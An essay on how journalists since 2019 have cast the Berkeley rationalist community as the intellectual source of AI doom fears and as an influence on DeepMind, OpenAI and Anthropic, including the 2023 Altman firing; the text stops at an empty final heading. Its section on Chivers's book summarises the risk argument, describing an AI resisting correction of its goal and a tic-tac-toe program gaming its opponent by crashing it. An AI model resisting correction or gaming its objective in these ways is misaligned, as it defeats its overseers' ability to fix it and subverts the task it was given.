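# How Journalists Portray the Rationalists as the Intellectual Core of AI Doomerism

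## Who the rationalists are, and Tom Chivers's 2019 portrait of them

The rationalists are a community of bloggers, programmers and researchers that formed in the late 2000s around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members study systematic errors in human thinking and try to overcome them, and many believe that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone. The name has nothing to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. The group is small and is centred in Berkeley, California. Since 2019, journalists have nonetheless given it a large part in the story of AI, describing how its members developed the fear of AI catastrophe and brought it to the companies building the technology.

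Most of the community's institutions trace back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who left school after eighth grade and taught himself from then on. In 2000, at twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2006 he began a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts covered psychology, probability and quantum mechanics, and gradually led readers to his theory of AI. In 2009 he collected them as the "Sequences" on a new site, LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a MIRI spin-off, began teaching the same habits of thought in residential workshops in 2012. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, several of LessWrong's best writers soon started their own blogs. One of them, the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander, won readers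 far outside the community with Slate Star Codex.

Effective altruism (EA), the movement to do the most good with given resources, shares people and donors with the rationalists. But it came out of charity evaluation and Oxford moral philosophy, and it has its own institutions.

It is hard to say where the rationalist community ends. "Child's Play", an article quoted in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), describes it as a major intellectual movement, a nerdy Bay Area subculture or a small network of friends and lovers, and leaves the choice to the reader. Tom Chivers, the British science journalist who wrote the first book about the group, described it to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2022), in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?*, as a set of concentric circles. People who live in Berkeley group houses and work for rationalist organisations are at the centre. People who have read Slate Star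 Codex a few times are at the edge, and most of them would not call themselves rationalists. A reporter can easily find rationalists inside AI companies by defining the group broadly, or unusual living arrangements by defining it narrowly. An article becomes misleading when it uses both definitions and treats the results as one group.

A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity, and the label is often hostile. A person's "p(doom)", written in the notation of probability theory, is their stated probability that this will happen. Stating one suits the rationalists, who like to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should move an old estimate. Two people's figures are comparable only if they mean the same catastrophe over the same period, and often they don't.

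### Four claims in one phrase

A reporter who calls the rationalists the intellectual core of AI doomerism may mean any of four things. The origin claim is that they first developed the case for AI catastrophe. The influence claim is that they shaped the founding, funding, staff or outlook of the leading AI companies. The motive claim is that rationalist or EA beliefs explain a particular act, such as the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The dismissal argument is that the community is odd, or has done harm, and so its warnings about AI deserve little trust.

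Dated texts can settle the claim about origin, but the claim about influence requires records of money and hiring, and the claim about motive requires testimony from the people who acted. The dismissal argument requires a reason to think that the character of the people giving a warning bears on whether it is true. That argument was already in circulation when Chivers's book came out. *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (Wood, 2019) describes critics who first argue that superintelligence is no danger and then add that the people worrying about it are egotists, the wrong sort of expert, or a cult.

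Claims about where an idea originated easily turn into claims about whom it influenced. Reviewing a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote in 2025, the New Statesman (2025) recalled his earlier view that people could align a dangerous AI with human values, then added that "OpenAI's Superalignment Team took this idea and ran with it". OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people. The quoted sentence treats the idea as Yudkowsky's, which is an origin claim, and implies that OpenAI got it from him, which is an influence claim. That may be right, but the team could have got the idea from any of several other writers, and the reviewer gives no evidence of where it came from.

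### A curiosity, before 2019

Magazines had covered the rationalists years earlier, mostly as a Californian oddity. *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015) describes Sam Frank's visits to a CFAR weekend and to MIRI's office, where young men lay on beanbags among whiteboards. Frank presented the rationalists as one of several futurist tribes, alongside cryptocurrency enthusiasts and admirers of the investor Peter Thiel. He briefly and accurately summarised their argument that an AI told to make paperclips might take human bodies apart for material, out of mere indifference. He added that AI researchers did not agree that such a runaway was possible or that a team of rationalists was the best defence.

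Frank also printed figures from a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, which don't fit well with the site's later image. When asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out at least 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, the readers ranked an engineered pandemic first, environmental collapse second and unfriendly AI third.

A year later, in the New York Times Magazine article *The Happiness Code*, Kahn (2016) described a four-day, $3,900 CFAR workshop at which a programmer practised leaving his comfort zone by removing his shirt. She gave AI risk a few paragraphs and misdescribed it, writing that Yudkowsky feared machines would become sentient, conceal the fact and decide to eliminate us. The argument Frank had summarised involves neither consciousness nor hostility. Kahn also treated Yudkowsky's posts on civilisation-ending AI as one more eccentricity, listing them with his lack of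 schooling and his openness about polyamory before writing that CFAR had become popular "despite this". The LessWrong post *[Link] The Happiness Code, New York Times on CFAR* still called the piece mostly positive, apart from some eye-rolling. The Gulf Times column *Can you make your own happiness* said Kahn had made the workshop sound a bit cultish.

Neither reporter had much reason to claim that the rationalists were influential, because OpenAI did not exist when Frank's article appeared and was a month old when Kahn's did.

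### *The AI Does Not Hate You*

Chivers came to the subject in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the Telegraph. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, wrote to tell Chivers that he had understood the book. Chivers read the Sequences and the back catalogue of Slate Star Codex. An article on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, led a literary agent to suggest a book.

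Chivers had only partial access to the rationalists. He flew to California, took a room above a Berkeley nightclub and, as he told Greenberg, tried to get people to talk to him. Some did, but Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions over Skype, and one senior rationalist refused to go on the record, fearing that publicity would turn AI risk into a political quarrel like the one over IQ. When a user of the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit warned the others to expect a hatchet job, Scott Alexander bet him $1,000, payable to charity, that the book would be fair, and won.

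*The AI Does Not Hate You* appeared in Britain in June 2019. Its title comes from a remark by Yudkowsky, who meant that an AI could kill people without feeling anything about them, simply because it had another use for their atoms. Chivers explains the reasoning behind the remark. A computer pursues the goal its makers wrote down, which may differ from the one they had in mind. He compares this to Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He also gives a real example, a tic-tac-toe program that learned to play moves billions of squares from the board, which made its opponent run out of memory and crash. Greater intelligence does not fix this problem, because skill at reaching goals is separate from what those goals are. The system also has a reason to resist having its goal corrected. A chess program that no longer aimed to win at chess would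 win fewer games, so keeping that goal helps it win. In a machine far more capable than people, a small mistake in the goal could therefore be fatal.

Chivers's account is weak on why other AIs could not stop a bad one. Peter McCluskey (2019), who had been close to the movement since before it separated from transhumanism, complained in *Book review* that Chivers only hints at the reason. Many leading rationalists answer that the first system past some threshold would gain a decisive lead over all the rest. McCluskey calls that position controversial. It matters because a single faulty goal need not end the world if many systems of similar strength hold one another in check.

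Chivers reports the worst things people told him about the community, including one critic's claim that it was a sex cult and another's that it was a money-making cult. He responds with Scott Alexander's idea of the "noncentral fallacy", which means applying a damning word to something that fits the definition but lacks what makes typical cases bad, such as calling Martin Luther King a criminal because he broke the law. He treats polyamory as a real feature of the group but no great scandal. According to the LessWrong post *Discussion Thread*, he explains that far-right writers gathered at the community's edges because a forum that discusses any idea civilly will attract people whom nobody else will talk to. In the 2013 survey, forty respondents, about 2.4 per cent, called themselves reactionaries. Chivers also reports Hanson's complaint that the rationalists were vain enough to think they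 could rebuild everything from scratch. McCluskey thought this was partly fair to MetaMed, a failed medical research company that some of them had founded, but unfair to LessWrong, which mostly copied Reddit.

The emotional centre of the book is Crowley's remark to Chivers that he did not expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Later a rationalist led Chivers through a CFAR exercise for finding the source of a disagreement with oneself, and Chivers found himself crying. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019), a leading article prompted by the book, dwelt on both moments.

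Chivers's verdict was cooler. A reviewer on the Goodreads page for *The Rationalists* (2019), one of the book's later titles, reports that he began with a risk estimate below 1 per cent and ended at about 14. That figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, multiplying roughly 80 per cent for human-level AI within a century by 17 per cent for a very bad outcome (0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14). The result is a rough p(doom). If the 17 per cent is a share of researchers, as the reviewer says, it is not strictly a probability. Chivers had read the rationalists at length and interviewed some of them, but he based his number on surveys of the wider AI profession, which matters for judging the book as testimony.

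In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* reprints, Chivers credits the rationalists with making AI as an existential risk "mainstream", a topic for sensible adults and no longer for "fringe nerds on an email list". He saw a small but real chance that people would one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom, LessWrong and an older mailing list named SL4 had saved the world.

Insiders liked the book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, thought it was nearly the only outsider's study to judge the rationalists' ideas by how true or false they were, where others judged them by how quirky or offensive they were. Aaronson was hardly neutral, since Chivers counts him as a member of the community and defends him in a row over a blog comment on feminism. But Aaronson also wrote that he still did not know whether misaligned AI was worth worrying about in the next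 500 years. When the New York Times published its article on Slate Star Codex in 2021, Aaronson recommended Chivers's book in *A grand anticlimax* as a much better guide.

Outsiders liked the book less. Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, found it "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new book by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, whom he pointedly placed outside "the cultists". Yet he wrote that even if the rationalists were a doomsday sect, the danger might need attention, as an unlikely asteroid strike does. The sharpest criticism came in a two-star Goodreads review that called the book half science reporting and half fan letter. The reviewer suspected that Chivers had found most of the objections to the AI argument in the rationalists' own writings, with the answers already attached. The cult chapter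 partly supports this suspicion, since the defence it offers came from Scott Alexander.

### Who had the idea first

Chivers wrote that the rationalists made the idea mainstream. Later coverage often changes this to say that they came up with it, which is wrong, because the idea is decades older. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. A few years later he illustrated the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, the tale behind Chivers's *Fantasia* brooms. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people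 at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention we need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

So the misread goal and the runaway improvement were both in print before Yudkowsky was born. He did not even start out as a worrier. According to Harper's, he founded his institute in the belief that he could bring superhuman intelligence forward by twenty years. What he added, once he had changed his mind, was the insistence that making such a machine safe is a technical problem which somebody must solve beforehand, together with attempts at a solution. One of them, from 2004, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He also added an institute and a readership. The reviewer in Asterisk's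 *More Was Possible* traces the full doom story to mailing lists, white papers and the two blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008, and finds much the same story in Yudkowsky's 2025 book. (LessWrong opened only in 2009, so the early credit belongs to Overcoming Bias and the lists.)

Bostrom is a harder case, because much of the credit is his. He published the paperclip example in 2003. He later gave the separation of intelligence from goals its standard name, the orthogonality thesis, and *Superintelligence* put the whole argument into academic form. Poole credits that book with popularising the modern version of the problem, and Aaronson, replying to a reader under his review, called it decisive in alerting Bill Gates, Elon Musk and government officials to the risk. Bostrom had some claim to being a rationalist, since he had moved in the same transhumanist circles as Yudkowsky and wrote for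 Overcoming Bias. But he was an Oxford academic, and according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, his Future of Humanity Institute got its start in 2005, before either blog existed, from a donor the university had cultivated.

The origin claim therefore holds only in its weaker form, that the rationalists were among the first to develop the case. They and Bostrom turned earlier scientists' passing warnings into a connected argument that people worked on full time. If Bostrom counts as an ally rather than a member, the rationalists share that credit with him, and the book that did most to reach powerful people came from outside their movement.

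## The claim that rationalists shaped the AI companies

The claim that rationalists influenced AI companies reached a mass audience in February 2021, when Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, wrote about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. People then argued mostly about race, feminism and Alexander's surname. Few argued about what Metz wrote on the origins of OpenAI and DeepMind, the London lab that built AlphaGo, though it has proved more accurate than much of the article.

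### The blog and the surname

Metz was reporting the story by June 2020. Alexander (2020) wrote in the note that replaced his blog that Metz had promised a mostly positive piece about a gathering place for people in tech that had been early to understand parts of the coronavirus story. Alexander blogged under his first and middle names and practised psychiatry under his surname. He thought patients who could read his opinions every day would end up in the wrong sort of relationship with him, and he feared for his safety. *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow* (Keys, 2020) repeats his account of a disgruntled reader who posed as an unhappy patient and contacted his clinic to get him fired. Metz told Alexander that Times policy required real names.

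In late June Alexander took down every post except his explanation, which by his count 513,000 people read. About 8,000 people signed a petition, organised by his supporters, asking the Times to leave out his surname. They included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Peter Singer. Eileen Murphy, the paper's chief spokeswoman, told Keys that the Times does not discuss what it may publish, but that with newsworthy or influential people it aims "to give readers all the accurate and relevant information we can". Critics replied that the Times had recently let a host of the podcast *Chapo Trap House* appear under a pseudonym.

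Gideon Lewis-Kraus told the story in the New Yorker that July. He had written for the Times's magazine and found it ludicrous that anyone at the paper would order a reporter to take down a niche blogger. In his view, the rationalists, who study cognitive bias, had mistaken a series of accidents for a sinister pattern, while investors such as Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham had treated Alexander as a martyr in their own fight with the press. The economist David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, thought the piece perceptive and reasonably fair, and noted that it left out Alexander's real surname.

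For a while Alexander half agreed with Lewis-Kraus. When he started blogging again in January 2021, under his full name, he wrote that the Times had probably wanted a fairly boring article and hadn't expected him to care so much about anonymity. Metz's article came out three weeks later, and Alexander decided it was retaliation after all.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

*Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) presented the blog Slate Star Codex as a way to understand how many tech leaders think. Sam Altman had told Metz that it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future." Metz also wrote that the voices on the blog included white supremacists and neo-fascists.

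Metz covered the history of the AI labs in a few sentences. In his account, Yudkowsky introduced two young researchers, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, to Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel's firm invested in their new company, DeepMind. Elon Musk, who shared their fear of AI, then helped found OpenAI as a competitor, and both labs hired from the rationalist community. Metz wrote that Legg and Hassabis, like the rationalists, believed AI could turn on humanity, and therefore considered themselves among the few people ready to build it safely.

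In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander answered four charges, none of them about AI. The most disputed was that he had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", whom Metz introduced as the proponent of a link between race and IQ. In the post, Alexander had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old trucker probably can't be retrained as a programmer and should get a basic income. The passage touches on heredity and class but not race. Metz had also written that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had long since crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it. As for his supposed ties to Thiel, Alexander said they had met once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences.

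Aaronson conceded that the article contained no false statements but listed fourteen objections to it. He was bothered by its insinuations. Metz had called Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher" without mentioning that Stuart Russell and other recognised experts credit him with a central role in AI safety. Aaronson objected only to the tone of the DeepMind passage, which he thought made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. A few days later, in *On standing up sans backbone*, he withdrew his offer to keep working with Metz.

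Matthew Yglesias called the article terrible in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He summarized its argument as saying that influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, that the blog has views on race and gender that progressives dislike, and that Silicon Valley is therefore a hotbed of racism and sexism. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people read plenty that they disagree with. He also pointed out that the columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read the blog, so its readers weren't only in tech. He thought Metz had missed the most radical thing about the rationalists, effective altruism, by giving it only one passing sentence.

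Tanner Greer made the most direct objection to the claim of influence. In *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, he wrote that the rationalists are not representative of Silicon Valley and have "far, far less influence there than the Times would have its readers imagine". He suspected that the Times exaggerated because it had a stronger reason to upend a psychiatrist's life if his blog helped to explain the sins of big tech than if it merely had some billionaire readers. But he thought talk of a "hit job" was silly, and blamed a newsroom where editors settle on a narrative first and reporters then look for stories to fit it.

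Greer's estimate is no better documented than Metz's, since neither man counted anything. They were also partly talking about different things. A group can have little influence across an industry of many thousands of firms and still have a lot in two or three AI labs.

### Metz's defence

Metz answered his critics in March 2024 in a long interview with Zack Davis, a longtime rationalist who had fallen out with the community's leaders. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (Davis, 2024) is an edited transcript. Metz said that the Murray passage was true, that Alexander and his circle often danced around the subject of race, and that much unpublished reporting supported the article. He also said that he had found Alexander's surname in under five minutes. He said that a newspaper withholds a fact about an influential person only for a very good reason, such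 as danger in a war zone, and that professional ethics were Alexander's concern. Alexander had by then published the name himself.

The general defence is sound, because a reporter need not share his subject's view of what is relevant, and critics belong in the story. It works less well for the Murray sentence, where readers will naturally suppose that Alexander agreed with Murray about race. If Metz had evidence that he did, he should have included it.

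They also disagreed about Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and rationalist. Metz had written that she felt discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair. Piper told Davis that the conversation had been about whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She said she had suggested checking this against the blog's annual reader survey, which was a good suggestion. Metz replied that he had gone over the sentence with her before publication and she had not objected.

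Some outsiders accepted the premise of Metz's article but doubted its execution. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) considered tech titans' ties to the far right a serious story, but found it wild to put Slate Star Codex at the center of it. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* excused Metz on practical grounds, arguing that reporters end up studying what investors like Thiel and Marc Andreessen read because these investors don't say plainly what they think of liberal democracy.

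Metz's choice of Slate Star Codex also fits badly with his own history of the labs. Alexander started the blog in February 2013, more than two years after DeepMind was founded. DeepMind's links to the rationalists came through Yudkowsky, his institute and its conference.

### Testing the links

Writers who claim that rationalists shaped the AI companies often don't specify how. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie writes that the tech companies are full of rationalists, and that Thiel, Musk and Altman have all been influenced by the movement or adopted ideas from it or from effective altruism. That could mean that rationalists introduced founders to investors, provided money, supplied staff, persuaded people that AI was dangerous, or had a say in what the companies did. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and proof that rationalists introduced founders to investors would not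 show that they had a say in what the companies did.

The best-known link between the rationalists and DeepMind is the introduction of its founders to Thiel. Yudkowsky, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on smarter-than-human AI, in 2006. The 2010 programme lists both Legg and Hassabis as speakers. Hassabis has often said that he got Thiel's attention at a party at Thiel's house by talking about chess instead of asking for money. The claim that Yudkowsky personally made the introduction comes from Metz's reporting, which other journalists have repeated.

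Thiel's early investment is well established. He also gave to Yudkowsky's institute for years, but he didn't belong to the rationalist community in any ordinary sense. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, also invested early and is a much better example of a rationalist investor.

Legg shared the belief. The Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute gave him a prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview published on LessWrong he called AI the number one risk of the century. But he has traced his expectation of human-level AI to a Kurzweil book he read around 2000, so Yudkowsky wasn't his only source. Metz's statement that DeepMind hired from the community is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on who counts as a member. Nobody has shown that rationalists controlled the lab, and Google bought it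 in 2014.

In February 2023 Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Reporters are right to rely on his account of OpenAI's founding, because he took part in it, but his claim about DeepMind is hearsay. He was also writing more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, and partly to tease a man who wanted his company shut, so "more than anyone else" shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

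Documents from the time give the claim some support. In a 2015 blog post on the dangers of machine intelligence, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. That May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Fear of AI was plainly part of his motive, but so was distrust of Google, and that distrust did not come from the rationalists.

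Metz mentioned to Davis that OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit by Musk referred to Slate Star Codex. The reference is in a January 2016 email that links to "Should AI Be Open?", a post in which Alexander argued that a lab that gave away its research might hand dangerous AI to the least careful people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. No other record comes as close to showing that a Slate Star Codex post influenced a decision at an AI company. The exchange shows that OpenAI's leaders took the argument seriously, though they may have had other reasons for secrecy.

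Effective altruists, more than rationalists, gave OpenAI money and had a formal say in running it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the EA-aligned foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, granted the company $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. The foundation disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The board seat gave Karnofsky some control over the company, though how EA-linked directors used their seats in 2023 is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky had no such control, and he regarded the launch of OpenAI as a disaster.

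Anthropic has the closest documented ties of the three. Former OpenAI staff, including both Amodeis, founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first big funding round, $124 million that May, and Moskovitz also invested, according to the company's announcement. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor later convicted of fraud, led the next round. Amazon and Google have since invested far more. Anthropic has also hired people from the community's institutions, including Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher. It also set up a trust with the power to elect a majority of its directors, and the first trustees included Christiano and the head of an EA organisation. Of these ties, the trust comes closest to control, though Anthropic designed it and chose those trustees itself.

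Anthropic's founders nonetheless distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Metz found such denials telling. In a conversation Davis (2025) recorded that October, he said Dario Amodei had been roughly the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities, and now says he is not an effective altruist. Metz added that everyone in the community denies belonging to it.

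The pledge is good evidence that Amodei was once close to EA, but it concerns charity and doesn't commit signers to any view about AI. Treating a denial as a sign of membership is also risky, since people who had left or never joined would say the same thing. The funding announcement and the hires are better evidence because they don't depend on how people describe themselves.

Fear of AI also reached these companies by routes other than the rationalists. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis (2025) told Metz that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, rates the danger above 50 per cent and clearly didn't get this from Yudkowsky's fiction. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, answered that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him, and that "this community" had still "driven a lot of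 what is happening here". Both points can be true. Hinton began warning the public in 2023, after all three companies were founded, so his example is more useful for explaining why the fear spread later than why anyone founded a lab.

### Roose's profile and Metz's book

In September 2025 the Times published a profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, another of its technology writers, timed to the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Roose began by recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 per cent chance AI would kill him. He then credited Yudkowsky with a role in the companies' early history, citing Altman's tribute and the introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

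Readers found it ironic that Yudkowsky, who wants all such work stopped, had helped start the race. He had told clever and ambitious people that whoever built AGI would decide the future, and some of them concluded that they had better build it first. Altman made much the same point in his tweet, with some relish.

Yudkowsky's part in the AI race is ironic, but nobody knows how large it was. Neural networks were advancing quickly by 2012 for reasons unconnected with LessWrong, and Google had the money to pursue them whether or not DeepMind existed. It is fair to say that Yudkowsky helped create particular labs and perhaps made the race start sooner. Rationalist influence also has limits, because if rationalists had controlled these companies, the companies would not be doing the work that Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, most wants stopped.

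Roose was apparently not the paper's first choice. Metz had emailed Davis on 2 September, saying he was writing a profile of Yudkowsky and asking for help with fact-checking. Davis guessed that Yudkowsky would talk to Roose but not to Metz, and asked Metz whether that was why Roose had taken over the story. Metz twice said "No comment". Many rationalists had refused to speak to him since 2021, and he told Davis he thought this was cult-like. Such a boycott may also hurt the boycotters, because it makes a reporter rely more on people who have fallen out with the group.

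Metz was by then working on a book about the community, and was still interviewing people for it in October 2025. In an email that August, Davis described the book's subject as an internet ideology that had been "a driving force in the shadows" behind the people making DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The description was Davis's, but Metz thanked him for the email and didn't correct it. One of Metz's main pieces of evidence was an old message to the SL4 mailing list. In Metz's summary, Yudkowsky said that he lacked the people to build a safe AI, that every movement needs a book, and that he would have to write one about rational thinking. The Sequences followed a few years later. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who was present, agreed that this had been the strategy and thought it was rather a nice one. The message is good evidence that Yudkowsky set out to recruit people, but he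 was recruiting for his own project, before the companies existed.

Davis told Metz that the story of weird people forming a doomsday cult and pulling strings in Silicon Valley was true as sociology. He feared only that Metz would leave out the arguments that had persuaded these people. Metz assured him that the book would be different from the articles. In August, Metz had told Davis that after years of covering the field, he could "recognize what someone is going to do based on their proximity to that ideology". When Davis asked in October what exactly he was seeing in such people, Metz replied that they looked at the world through a different lens from his own, but gave no example.

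## The claim that rationalist beliefs explain crises inside the companies

Metz remarked that he could tell what people would do from how close they were to the ideology. This is a very general claim about motive, whereas reporters usually make claims about the motive for a single act, such as a firing or a resignation.

To support the claim that a rationalist belief explains a crisis at a company, a reporter has to show that the person involved held the belief, acted on it, and would have acted otherwise without it. A person's ties to the rationalists or to effective altruism are fairly easy to document, and many articles stop there. But those ties don't show why the person acted. A vegetarian who quits a job at a steakhouse, for example, may have quit over the pay. Nobody can observe what a person would have done without the belief, so the best available check is to look at people who shared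 it and acted differently, and at people who lacked it and did the same thing.

### Anthropic in the summer of 2023

Four months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, Roose (2023) portrayed Anthropic in the Times as a company full of frightened people. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* described the several weeks he had spent at the company, which then had 160 employees, and ran under the headline "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". One worker told Roose that he often had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 20 per cent.

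Roose offered two explanations for the dread and didn't choose between them. The first was effective altruism, whose ethos he wrote that no major lab embodied as fully as Anthropic. He noticed staff using the movement's jargon and wearing its conference merchandise. The second came from Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, who said that many people arrived sceptical of long-term dangers and grew worried when they saw how fast the systems were improving. If Kaplan was right, much of the fear would have existed without the movement. He had some incentive to say this, since Anthropic was then distancing itself from the movement, but a reporter could test his explanation by asking employees when they had started to worry.

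The article doesn't mention the rationalists. It credits effective altruists with being among the first to fear AI catastrophe, although Yudkowsky's circle had been writing about it for years before effective altruism got its name in 2011.

Roose's reporting also shows that people can use the same fear to justify leaving the race to build advanced AI or trying to win it, which makes it hard to predict their conduct from their ideology. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that a developer who truly believed in the danger should stop building more advanced models. Dario Amodei replied that safety researchers need powerful models to study, that some discoveries that make models dangerous also help make them safe, and that if all conscientious people stayed out, only careless ones would be left.

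### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a strategist at a Georgetown University think tank; Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and gave no example. Within five days he had a deal to return. The company's outside lawyer had advised the directors to say little in public, so reporters had to explain the firing largely without their help.

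Journalists readily attributed Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI to fear of AI. In *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman’s Ouster at OpenAI*, Metz (2023) wrote that Sutskever had grown worried that the technology was dangerous and that Altman was not paying enough attention. He also reported that Sutskever resented his own diminished role, a motive unrelated to fear of AI. Metz wrote that the vote showed that a movement devoted to the fear of AI had become "an unavoidable part of tech culture". The subheading of the Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023) presented the firing as a sign of effective altruism's power and of its belief in slowing AI down. Bloomberg blamed the company's founding purpose, at least in its headline, *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman’s Shock Ouster From OpenAI* (2023). In Fortune, Roberts (2023) acknowledged that the full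 story was complicated and still unfolding, but thought it a safe bet that the debacle would make effective altruism even less popular.

The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* went furthest, concluding that the ouster "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". It cited OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap's statement that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance, and argued that if Altman had done nothing wrong, the board's complaint about his candour was a pretext. But Lightcap had also ruled out safety as the reason in the same sentence, and he attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The piece also claimed that all the remaining directors had links to effective altruism. It documented links for Toner and McCauley, but for Sutskever it cited only his fear of AI, and it gave no evidence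 for D'Angelo, who cast the fourth vote.

The board made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive on 19 November, after it had fired Altman. His appointment seemed to fit the claim that rationalist beliefs explained the firing. VICE introduced him as a self-professed "doomer". 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that he put the chance of an AI apocalypse at between 5 and 50 per cent, and that Yudkowsky had named a character after him in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Shear wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that he threatened to quit unless the board told him why it had acted. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither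 makes him look like an ally who knew about the plan beforehand.

Much of the coverage also treated rationalism and effective altruism as one movement. Metz wrote that McCauley and Toner had ties to "the Rationalist and Effective Altruist movements, a community" that feared AI could destroy humanity. But the ties that The Daily Beast documented were to effective altruism and related Oxford institutions: the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy, and a governance institute that grew out of Bostrom's. The 404 Media podcast episode *OpenAI, Harry Potter Fanfic, and Hackers Who Gamble* called Yudkowsky's novel a deliberate recruiting tool for the effective altruist movement. He began it in 2010, before that movement had a name, to teach the habits of thought in the Sequences. Readers could easily conclude from this coverage that rationalists had fired Altman, though almost all the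 evidence was about effective altruists.

Some of the people pressing this explanation had a stake in it. OpenAI executives had worried before the firing that the press saw them as "a bunch of effective altruists". During the crisis, according to the unsigned summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, Altman's communications adviser Chris Lehane presented the directors as rogue effective altruists staging a coup and urged a hard-hitting social media campaign. It suited Altman's side for people to discuss the directors' philosophy instead of his candour. That doesn't make the explanation false, and Metz had his own sources.

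### What the later record adds

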